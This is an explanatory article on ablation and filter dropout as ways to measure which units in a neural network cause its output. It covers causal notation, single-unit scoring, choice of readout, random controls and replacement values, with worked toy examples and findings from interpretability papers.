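# Filter dropout and ablation as estimates of which units in a neural network cause its output

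## Units, interventions and the question being asked

A neural network is a large calculation that is trained rather than written by hand. Training automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the calculation gives good answers on examples. The trained network's inner parts have no labels, so to find out which ones an output depends on, researchers switch some off and measure what changes. In ablation, the researcher chooses which part to switch off. Filter dropout switches off a random subset of the filters in an image-processing network, and researchers who use it to measure importance repeat this many times with a new subset each time.

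*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why it matters which parts of a network cause its output. When a language model refuses a request, the refusal might be caused by parts that respond to toxic content, or by parts that respond only to the mention of a demographic group. The model's behavior on that prompt is the same in both cases, but a model that refuses because of toxic content is much more likely to behave sensibly on new prompts.

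### Inside a trained network

The simplest networks are stacks of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, its activations, which it computes from the activations of the layer below. In the notation of Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, neuron i first forms a weighted sum of the activations y beneath it,

z_i = w_i · y + b_i,

and then applies a fixed nonlinear function f to get its own activation, f(z_i). A common choice of f is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights w and the biases b by lowering the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. After training the weights stay put, while the activations change with every input.

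Many image classifiers use convolutional layers. A filter in such a layer is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, or across the output of the previous layer, and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Its output over the whole image is called a feature map. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and those in middle layers to textures, while units near the output respond to whole objects. The networks are big. AlexNet, the classifier that made the approach famous in 2012, has 60 million weights and biases in only eight layers.

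Language models mostly use another layout, the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer l as

z^l = z^(l−1) + a^l + m^l,

where z is the stream, a is the output of an attention layer and m the output of a small two-layer network. Attention moves information between token positions. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights, and their outputs add up. At the top, a last matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities for the next token. An image classifier likewise ends in logits, one per class.

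A unit is a part of the network that a researcher can switch off on its own, such as a hidden neuron, a filter or an attention head. The readout is the quantity the researcher records before and after switching off the unit, such as a logit, a log-probability, the loss or the accuracy.

### Tracking a class without producing it

A filter can be strongly active on nearly every photograph of a dog and quiet on everything else, yet contribute little or nothing to the classifier's "dog" logit. The next layer may put almost no weight on the filter, or its effects along two routes may cancel. To find out whether the filter affects the logit on a given photograph, we need to answer a counterfactual question: what would the logit have been if the filter had been off?

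A unit's weights are also not enough to determine how much it affects the output. *Skeletonization*, a paper by Mozer and Smolensky from the end of the 1980s, gives the reasons. Large outgoing weights may cancel one another, the units they lead to may already be near the top or bottom of their range, or those units may have weak connections of their own. A unit with a nearly constant activation does no more than a bias would.

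In their smallest experiment, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four inputs, A to D, on ten patterns in which the inputs' correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. Input A alone was enough to solve the task, but the trained weights still followed the correlations, averaging 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 over 100 runs. Relevance, which they defined as the error without an input minus the error with it, was 5.36 for A, negligible for B, 0.06 for C and 0.00 for D. Judged by its weight, B would have seemed more than a third as important as A.

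The same gap appears in far larger systems. Researchers often study language models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss probes that recover a word's part of speech from the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy. This accuracy doesn't show that BERT uses parts of speech, because probes of similar capacity also score well on random labels, so part of the accuracy comes from the probe itself. Joshi and colleagues also cite work that found no correlation between how easily a probe extracts a property and how much the model's task performance depends on it.

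*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from studies of human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised the object.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) still finds this confusion in research on models that reason in hidden activations rather than written text, where claims about the reasoning often rest on such readings alone. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) states the stricter standard that changing only the internal quantity must change the output in the direction the claim predicts.

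### Setting a unit by hand

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a notation for this kind of change. In a structural causal model, some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that computes its value from other variables. An intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the equation for Z with the constant z. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) specifies that all other equations stay the same. The intervention therefore changes the variables that depend on Z, but not the variables that Z depends on.

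A neural network fits this definition with almost no effort. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three equations:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2).

The input X comes from outside the network, H1 and H2 are the two hidden layers, and Y is the output. To switch off one neuron in the second layer, one computes H1 and H2 as usual, sets that neuron's entry in H2 to zero, and then computes Y. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that every feedforward network (one without loops) has a matching structural causal model. A recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in, must first be unrolled into separate time steps.

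Researchers can intervene directly on a neural network, because its equations are known exactly and anyone with access to the weights can set any variable to any value. By contrast, someone who studies smoking must usually infer its effect from people who chose to smoke, and account for the other ways those people differ from non-smokers. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) gives the textbook formula for calculating an intervention's effect from observations, but does not use it. With so many interconnected filters, the formula would take a great deal of computation, whereas it is easy to run the network with the filters set to zero and average the results over a dataset.

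If m(x) is the readout on input x, the effect of switching off unit i is

m(x) − m(x | do(h_i = 0)),

where h_i is the unit's activation. Zero is one possible replacement value among several. Chattopadhyay and colleagues distinguish the effect on an individual input from the average effect over many, and the two can differ a good deal: a unit that matters on one photograph in a thousand has a tiny average effect.

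There is some dispute about whether such a rerun answers the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. For refusals, one can ask whether certain activations correlate with refusing, whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, or whether a given change would have made the model refuse on a particular prompt. They argue that interpretability papers often state conclusions of the third kind based on evidence about the rate of refusal. To answer a counterfactual in Pearl's scheme, one must infer the background conditions behind the run that actually happened and hold them fixed.

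This objection seems weak for a single unit in an ordinary network. Asiaee notes that such a network contains no randomness once the input is given, so there are no unseen background conditions to infer, and the rerun gives exactly the output that would have occurred. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. For example, "had the model not recognised the request as harmful" does not specify an edit, because nobody can list the activations that make up the recognition. The objection also applies when a claim extends from tested inputs to untested ones.

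McGrath and colleagues stress that treating a network as a causal model implies nothing about whether the network has learned causal facts about the world. Ablation also tests only one of the two conditions in the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causation, which Mueller and colleagues take as their starting point. Lewis required that the effect occur if the cause does and fail to occur if the cause does not. The ordinary run shows the unit on and the output present, and ablation checks what happens without the unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore classifies ablation as a test of necessity. Testing sufficiency requires a different experiment, in which the researcher starts from an input that lacks the relevant information, restores only the component under study, and checks whether the behaviour appears.

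### Dropout, ablation and pruning

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout as a training method to reduce overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. The method leaves out a random half of the hidden units on each training example, so that no unit can be useful only when a few particular others are present.

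To apply dropout during training, Srivastava and colleagues multiply each unit's activation by a random number r, which is 1 with a fixed keep probability and 0 otherwise. They draw new values of r for each training example. The next layer receives only the surviving activations, and the weight update for that example uses the same thinned network. A network with n units contains 2^n thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights. After training, every unit stays on and its outgoing weights are multiplied by the keep probability, so that the next layer receives on average the same input as during training. On a standard set of handwritten digits, dropout reduced the error from about 1.60% to 1.35%.

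Training with dropout does not measure the importance of units, because it changes the weights and no one records the effect of removing each unit. Dropout used as a probe applies the same masks to a trained network with fixed weights and records the readout for each mask. Narendra and colleagues, for instance, zeroed a random 10% of the filters in a layer of trained image classifiers, a keep probability q of 0.9, to gather data for a simplified causal model of the network. The choice of q affects which claim is being tested. Asiaee, who uses random masks to swap in activations from another input, observes that swapping each coordinate with probability 0.1 tests a claim about mild disturbance, while a probability of 0.5 tests a much more demanding one.

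Ablation also leaves the weights unchanged, but the researcher picks the unit. Ablating a filter means overwriting its feature map at every position in the image. Narendra and colleagues use "ablation testing" in a different sense, for removing a component, retraining the network without it and comparing the two results. Retraining shows whether a network can learn to do without the component, while overwriting an activation shows whether the existing network relies on it. The two tests can easily disagree, because a network may rely on a component that it could do without after retraining.

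Pruning permanently removes units or connections, usually to make a network small enough for a phone or another limited device. People often retrain the network afterwards, which is legitimate because the aim is a good small network, not an explanation of the large one. Crude measures of importance can also be good enough for pruning. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that the summed size of a feature map's weights is among the best guides to what to prune, even though weights were misleading in the four-input example.

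### Lesions and early pruning

Long before anyone trained a large network, neuroscientists were damaging or silencing brain regions to see which behaviour failed. The result can depend heavily on how the region is removed. Hu and colleagues describe a song region in the zebra finch where brief silencing disrupts singing at once, while permanent destruction impairs the song for a time before it recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits that would otherwise have worked, so the immediate loss overstates what the region itself contributes. Silencing the region resembles overwriting an activation, and recovery after its destruction resembles retraining, though a brain and a network may adjust differently.

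In mice, experimenters silenced a motor-planning area on one side of the brain, and its activity pattern soon returned to normal after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Either side could apparently restore the other, and silencing only one side at a time would not have revealed this.

Removing one neuron at a time is technically very hard in a living brain. Barrett and colleagues point out that in an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit's response to any ablation, then undo the ablation and start again.

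In artificial networks, unit removal began with pruning. In 1988 Sietsma and Dow proposed training a network larger than the task needs and then cutting it down. They looked for units whose output never varied over the training patterns, which they could replace with a change of bias, and for units whose outputs rose and fell together, which they could merge. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues cite this work for the idea of removing units in pairs or larger groups to check for redundancy, and add that there are soon too many groups to test.

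Mozer and Smolensky wanted to understand networks as well as shrink them. They trained a network, removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated. One task was to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features, six of which correlated partly with the answer. Two features are enough, and the procedure found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would be expected to find one in 9.5% of runs. They had expected a network with spare units to use every unit, and were surprised by how often a network still met its performance target after losing a hidden unit, without retraining.

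Interest in interventions on hidden units was then low for a long time. According to Mueller and colleagues, it returned around 2017 and 2018, when researchers began forcing neurons on and off in image generators and translation systems, and it spread after 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues published a method for scoring the causal importance of neurons and attention heads in language models.

### Three toy networks

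Three very small networks are useful for comparing measures of importance, because one can work out every score by hand. Each has two units, h1 and h2, which are 1 when on and 0 when off. On the input of interest both are on. The networks differ only in how the output combines them:

- AVERAGE: (h1 + h2)/2
- EITHER: min(h1 + h2, 1)
- BOTH: max(h1 + h2 − 1, 0)

Ordinary network parts can compute AVERAGE, BOTH and EITHER. AVERAGE is a weighted sum of h1 and h2 with both weights equal to 1/2. BOTH is a single rectified neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. EITHER is h1 + h2 minus the output of the BOTH neuron.

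In all three networks, the output is 1 when both units are on and 0 when both are off. A researcher therefore cannot tell the networks apart by observing them on inputs where the two units always switch together, or by removing both units at once. Their outputs differ only when one unit is on and the other is off.

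## Removing one unit and measuring the change

A researcher can compare AVERAGE, EITHER and BOTH with one unit on and the other off by running each network as usual and removing a single unit. The same procedure works on trained networks of any size.

### The procedure

A researcher first makes four choices: which unit to remove, at what point in the calculation to overwrite it, what value to write there, and which readout to record. The researcher then runs an input through the intact network, runs the same input again with the overwrite in place, and subtracts the second reading from the first. For unit i, replacement value v and readout m, the ablation effect on input x is

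Δ_i(x) = m(x) − m(x | do(h_i = v)).

Averaging over N inputs gives the unit's effect on a dataset,

Δ_i = (1/N) · [Δ_i(x_1) + … + Δ_i(x_N)].

In the examples below v is zero unless stated otherwise, though other replacement values can change the result a good deal.

If the readout is a logit, a log-probability or the accuracy, a positive effect means the unit was helping. Removing a helpful unit raises the loss, so researchers who record the loss usually reverse the subtraction. Others reverse it for every readout, so it is worth checking the sign convention before comparing papers.

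*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) requires that the ablated network differ from the original only in the value of the removed part. The ablation effect therefore includes every change that the removal causes in later units.

The overwrite takes very little code. Researchers attach a small function, called a hook, to a named point in the network, where it can alter the activations. *The Hook System*, a manual page for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, gives a three-line function that zeroes one attention head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, do the same operation by multiplying each head's output by a mask variable, which is normally 1 and is set to 0 to remove the head.

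On the three toy networks, the procedure gives these scores:

| Network | Output with both on | Output without h1 | Effect of h1 | Effect of h2 | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERAGE | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| EITHER | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BOTH | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one unit at a time distinguishes the networks, but the scores are not shares of the output. The two effects add up to 1 in AVERAGE, 0 in EITHER and 2 in BOTH, although the output is 1 in each case. Each unit in EITHER scores 0 because removing it doesn't change the output as long as the other unit is on. These zeros are the most misleading scores because they could be read as showing that the units contribute nothing.

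Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same asymmetry for circuits in language models. Breaking one input changes the output of a working AND circuit but not of a working OR circuit. For OR circuits they recommend the opposite experiment, which starts from a run with both inputs broken and repairs one. Switching on one unit from that starting point raises the output by 1 in EITHER and does nothing in BOTH.

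### One score per filter

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, applies the procedure to image classifiers in order to detect adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered almost invisibly so that the classifier gets them wrong. The units are the filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used classifier, and the readout is P, the probability of the predicted class. Debbi removes one filter, leaves the others alone and reads off the new probability P′. The difference,

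CI = P − P′,

is the filter's "counterfactual information". Debbi counts a filter as a cause of the prediction if its CI is above zero. If the CI is negative, removing the filter raised the probability, which Debbi takes to mean that the filter supports some other class. The cutoff at zero is crude, since a filter that adds a millionth to the probability counts as a cause just like one that adds a half.

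The CI values of all the filters in the layer form a profile of the image. Each class has a prototype, which is the image that the network assigns to that class with the highest confidence. Debbi compares each image's profile with those of the prototypes. For 4,211 of 6,000 unaltered photographs, the right prototype was among the five most similar. After a simple attack that pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class, the number fell to 514. Single-filter effects therefore carry information about how the network reached its answer, but a detector based on this comparison would wrongly flag about 30% of ordinary photographs.

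One of Debbi's results looks like a problem with the readout. Under BIM, an attack that alters the image in many small steps, no filter had a positive CI. A related attack, PGD, also brought nearly all CI values to zero once Debbi doubled its strength. Debbi concludes that these images contain no causal features, but the network's output still has to pass through its last convolutional layer. A strong attack may push P so close to 1 that removing any one filter doesn't measurably change it, even if the removal lowers the logit. Recording the logit as well would show whether this happened.

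### Signed effects, absolute effects and cost

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used single-unit ablation as an "oracle", a standard for judging scores that take less computation. They took a VGG-16 network retrained to recognise 200 bird species and removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn. In the two layers they plot in full, many removals barely changed the loss, a few raised it a lot, and some lowered it slightly. The intact network's loss on the training images was only 0.00461, so it could fall very little.

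They define two scores from these measurements. Oracle-loss is the change in loss with its sign, and oracle-abs is the size of the change regardless of sign. To their surprise, accuracy held up better when they first removed the maps with the smallest oracle-abs than when they used oracle-loss and first removed the maps whose removal improved the loss most. They explain this by saying that a map with a large effect in either direction alters the calculation a great deal, and these disturbances accumulate as more maps are removed. They had also computed the ranking only once, on the intact network, so a map that seemed harmful then may not be harmful after a hundred others have been removed.

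Negative effects also occur in language models. Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model by removing, one at a time, each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. Their threshold was p < 0.01, so we would expect about one false positive in 96 tests.

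It also matters whether one takes the absolute value before or after averaging. Oracle-abs takes it after averaging over the dataset. For a faster score based on gradients, Michel and colleagues take it on each example before averaging, and they found this crucial. If a unit raises the right answer's logit by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is 0, and so is the absolute value of that average, but its average absolute effect is 2. The signed average is the right measure of whether the unit helps overall, but the average absolute effect seems better for measuring whether the network's outputs depend on the unit. However, the average absolute effect can't be negative, so a unit with many trivial effects in both directions also gets a positive score.

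Effects also vary a lot from input to input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of altering each connection between components of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. An average over 100 inputs would then have a standard error of about 5% of the mean, which is enough to separate strong connections from weak ones but not to rank connections of similar strength. Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrapping: resampling the original dataset with replacement at least 100 times, repeating the analysis on each sample, and reporting how much the conclusions change.

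The main practical limit is that every unit needs its own pass over the data. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the number of passes for attention heads as layers times heads per layer, which is 144 for BERT. Scoring the feature maps of VGG-16 takes 4,224 passes, and keeping the scores current during pruning requires scoring the remaining maps again after each removal. Testing every possible combination of maps would take 2^4224 evaluations, which is infeasible.

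### Cutting in the right place

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tests how far single-head ablation can be trusted in GPT-2 small. Huang concludes that a causal claim about a head requires checking that the ablation actually removed the head's contribution, using an output measure that is able to change, and comparing the result with matched controls on data not used to choose the head. The main run took just over three minutes on one processor, so there is little reason to skip these checks for a model of this size.

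The problem with the cut comes from the way an attention layer combines its heads. In GPT-2 small each head h produces a short list of numbers, z_h, at every token position. The layer joins the 12 lists end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection. This is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix, W_h, and adding up the results:

a = W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_12 z_12.

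Setting z_3 to zero before the multiplication removes head 3 by deleting exactly one term from the sum. An easy mistake is to zero the third twelfth of the finished output a instead. That part of a contains contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing it removes part of each head's contribution and leaves most of head 3's in place.

Huang found the late cut while auditing existing code. To see how much it matters, Huang scored all 144 heads both ways on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was in the top five under both cuts. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top fives shared no heads.

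The faulty version also produces a ranking with some large effects at the top, so the mistake can't be detected from its output. Before each experiment, Huang's code therefore runs automatic tests to check that the hook zeroes the requested head's numbers and no others, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

### A readout with room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. Accuracy on the copying task could fall, but it would stay the same if a removal made the model much less confident without changing its top answer.

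Log-probability avoids both problems here. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying. Although accuracy on copying was almost perfect, −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of only about 44%, so removing a unit could still noticeably raise or lower the log-probability.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested the language model OLMoE on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Xu replaced the output of each of five heads that attend to the repeated name with that head's average output. Accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the logits of the right name and the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Anyone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the heads didn't matter for this task.

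Log-probability has limits of its own. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it stops moving once the model is nearly certain, and they put most trust in the difference between the right answer's logit and a wrong one's. A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and removing a unit lowers the right answer's logit by 2:

| Readout | Model fairly sure: before and after | Model nearly certain: before and after |
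|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.5, then −0.5 | 7, then 5 |
| Log-probability | −0.20, then −0.97 | −0.001, then −0.007 |
| Probability | 82%, then 38% | 99.9%, then 99.3% |
| Accuracy | right, then wrong | right, then right |

The unit contributes the same amount in both columns, but its score is the same only when measured by logit difference. Measured by probability, the unit seems decisive in one column and negligible in the other.

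The logit difference can mislead as well. Removing a unit that raises the logits of both answers equally, such as one that only establishes that the next word should be a name, leaves the difference unchanged. The difference can also change because the wrong answer's logit moved and not the right one's, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits too. They generally advise computing several readouts, since each takes almost no extra compute once the network has run.

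The choice of metric can change where an effect seems to lie. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced activations at different token positions in GPT-2 XL to study how it recalls facts. The effect was more concentrated on the last token of the subject's name when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. They also warn that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

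### Compared with what?

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so before calling an attention head important, a researcher needs to know how much damage removing an ordinary head does.

Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured their effects on the second. The second half was needed because the top five of 144 heads rank highest partly by luck, so their first-half scores tend to overstate their effects on new prompts. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm), which cuts the probability by about a third.

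For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. For a second control, Huang drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, excluding the chosen heads. Their average effect was 0.051 nats. No set in either control reached 0.412 nats, which gives p = 0.001.

This result is less impressive than it looks from the p-value, because the ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical in the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). With a ranking that stable, the top five heads are bound to have larger effects than nearly any random five. The test confirms that the heads' large effects are not specific to the first 100 prompts, but it provides very little information about what the heads do.

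Matching by layer matters more in other cases. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, where the network first processes the text and removing heads tends to be disruptive whatever the task. When Xu ablated five early heads in the model OLMo on a task of continuing sequences such as days of the week, accuracy fell by 81 percentage points, but ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In another model, Pythia, ablating five heads chosen for a task of picking a later year lowered accuracy by 69 points, and ablating random heads from their layers didn't lower it at all. The drop in Pythia is smaller, but it is much better evidence that the chosen heads matter for their task.

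One random draw is not enough for such a comparison. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied sets of 100 heads in a model that answers questions about images. In one test they forced a set's attention onto a chosen part of the image and measured how far the answer followed. Random sets matched by layer scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have given almost any result. None of the 12 specially chosen sets did significantly better than its own random sets.

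The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If a chosen set beats all R random sets, its p-value is 1/(R + 1), the smallest possible. With 20 random sets that is 0.048, which is too weak after correcting for testing 12 chosen sets. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for their two best candidates in a second test, which blocked the heads from attending to the image. Both candidates beat every random set, by 17 to 19 standard deviations.

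Properties other than layer are also worth matching. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes small groups of neurons whose removal makes language models collapse on standard tests. To check whether unusually large weights could explain this, the study also removed the same number of neurons with the largest weights. Performance fell, but the models did not collapse. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on neurons that support a particular language. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by an equivalent amount did only about 1% as much damage, so the size of the shift can't explain the result.

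### Important for this task, or for everything?

A head can pass all of these controls without having any special connection with copying, because removing it may damage the model's output on every kind of text. Huang therefore measured how much removing the same five heads affected the addition task, and subtracted that from the effect on copying.

The difference between copying and addition was 0.139 nats. Removing one of these heads hurt addition by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds as much as it hurt copying. Random sets averaged a difference of 0.011, and p was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274, but removing these heads still hurt copying more than removing random heads did. On this evidence, the five heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but calling them copying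 heads is not justified.

Addition is arguably a poor comparison, since GPT-2 small can't do it. A lower log-probability on sums the model already gets wrong may reflect a change in how it guesses numbers. A task the model can do would give a clearer contrast. Kadir and Sonntag ask the same question about different images, and compare the damage when the object in question is visible with the damage when the image shows something else. Their two best sets scored about 0.12 on this contrast. Sets they built to cause general damage, including whole layers and random groups of 400 heads, scored at most 0.025.

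In DistilGPT2, the five heads that Huang selected passed the specificity test. The difference between copying and addition was 0.492 nats for these heads and 0.023 nats for random heads (p = 0.001). The same procedure therefore supports a claim about copying in DistilGPT2 but not in GPT-2 small.

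## What to put in place of the removed unit

Huang removed attention heads by setting their activations to zero, while Xu replaced each head's output with its average. Both methods are ordinary, but they can give very different scores, and a trained network has no built-in "off" value that would settle which is right. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component.

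Networks trained with dropout are a partial exception, because training regularly sets their units to zero and later layers learn to handle a zero as missing information. Li and Janson consider training networks this way to make zero ablation more accurate, but they see two drawbacks. Retraining changes the network that the researcher wanted to explain, and dropout encourages the network to spread the same computation over many units, which makes it harder to locate.

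### Five replacement values

For other networks, the researcher has to choose a replacement value, and with it a counterfactual question.

| Replacement value | Question | Information removed | Foreign signal introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the unit contributed nothing? | Its usual level and its response to the input | Possibly a level the unit never has |
| Dataset mean | What if the unit stayed at its usual level? | Its response to the input | An average that may fit no real input |
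| Value from a random input | What if the unit responded to some other input? | Its response to this input | Details of the other input |
| Value from a matched input | What if one detail were different, for this unit only? | That detail | The other input's version of the detail |
| Fitted constant | How well could the network do without the unit's information? | Its response to the input | As little as any constant allows |

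*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between replacing a head's output with zero and replacing it with the mean by splitting the output into its mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Using zero removes both parts, while using the mean removes only the deviation. Permanently replacing a component with its mean is the same as replacing it with a bias, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) note in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*.

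The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, but they pool the later positions because prompts differ in length. If only one prompt had a 20th token, the mean at position 20 would be that prompt's own activation, and substituting it would remove nothing.

Resampling replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input, so the replacement is always a value the unit can take. But that value carries information about the other input, and the result varies with the input drawn.

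In activation patching, the researcher usually chooses a second input that differs from the first in one respect. In one task, a model has to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The matched prompt changes the first year to 1801, so that almost any ending is valid. Copying a head's activation from this prompt removes the head's information about "12" but keeps its information about the rest of the sentence. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the copied value may be incompatible with its new context.

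Constructing matched inputs takes human ingenuity, and Li and Janson note that good pairs may be impossible to find for some tasks. The copied activation can also carry useful information, because the two inputs share most of their tokens.

### A unit that hovers near 5

Suppose a unit h has the values 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 on three equally common inputs. The readout is the activation of a neuron that computes max(h − 4, 0). In the intact network, the readouts are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

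| Replacement value | Readouts after removal | Average effect | Average absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean (5.0) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Random input | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 at random | 0 | 0.18 |

Setting the unit to zero eliminates the whole readout, because zero is far below the neuron's threshold of 4, while setting it to its mean hardly changes the readout. Both results are correct. The unit's steady level keeps the neuron on, which only zero ablation reveals. But the unit provides very little information about the input, so it explains little of why the network responds differently to different inputs. Mean ablation is better for studying those differences.

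Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can change the output more than replacing it with zero. Suppose a unit's activation h is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and the next neuron computes max(h − 0.5, 0). The mean of h is 1, a value h never takes. Setting h to 0 changes nothing on the nine inputs and lowers the next neuron's output by 9.5 on the tenth, for an average absolute change of 0.95. Setting h to 1 lowers the output by 9 on the tenth input but also raises it from 0 to 0.5 on the other nine, for an average absolute change of 1.35. If we square the changes before averaging, the mean has a slightly smaller effect than zero (8.3 against 9.0), because squaring gives more weight to the one large change.

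### Combinations that no input produces

A replacement value within a unit's normal range can still cause problems, because later layers use the values of many units together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the joint activations of two units for some class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first unit's value from the first input and the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. No input of that class produces this pair, even though each value is within its unit's normal range. The same problem arises for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

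An unusual combination is harmless to many claims if later layers don't respond to what is unusual about it. It is more worrying if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit in which one neuron computes max(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4, 0). This neuron is off on all four natural inputs, two from class A and two from class B. They then edit the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The neuron's activation rises to 0.5 and the circuit outputs A, while the two neurons that normally signal A stay off. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the edit had worked through those two neurons.

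In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether measuring how unusual the edited activations are can catch such cases. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models, so they knew which edits depended on those pathways. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying the edits that succeeded through a planted pathway. Holding later neurons within their normal ranges and checking how much of the decision disappeared worked better. However, this test became unreliable in the three larger models when the pathway used only an unusual combination of individually normal values.

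The danger may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful edits relied on later neurons outside their normal ranges, although this test would miss some hidden pathways. Li and Janson also argue that requiring normal combinations of neuron values is too strict. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any ablation creates a combination the network has never produced.

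Large replacements are still riskier than small ones. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a patching score includes interaction effects, which measure how much the component's effect depends on the states of other components. These interaction effects grow with the distance between the original and the replacement activation, and are negligible if the network's response is nearly linear between the two. For the unit near 5, the response is linear from 4.8 to 5.2 but bends as the activation falls to 0.

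### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson treat the choice of replacement value as an optimisation problem. They ask how well the network could have done without the component, and write in the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x | do(h = a)), M(x))].

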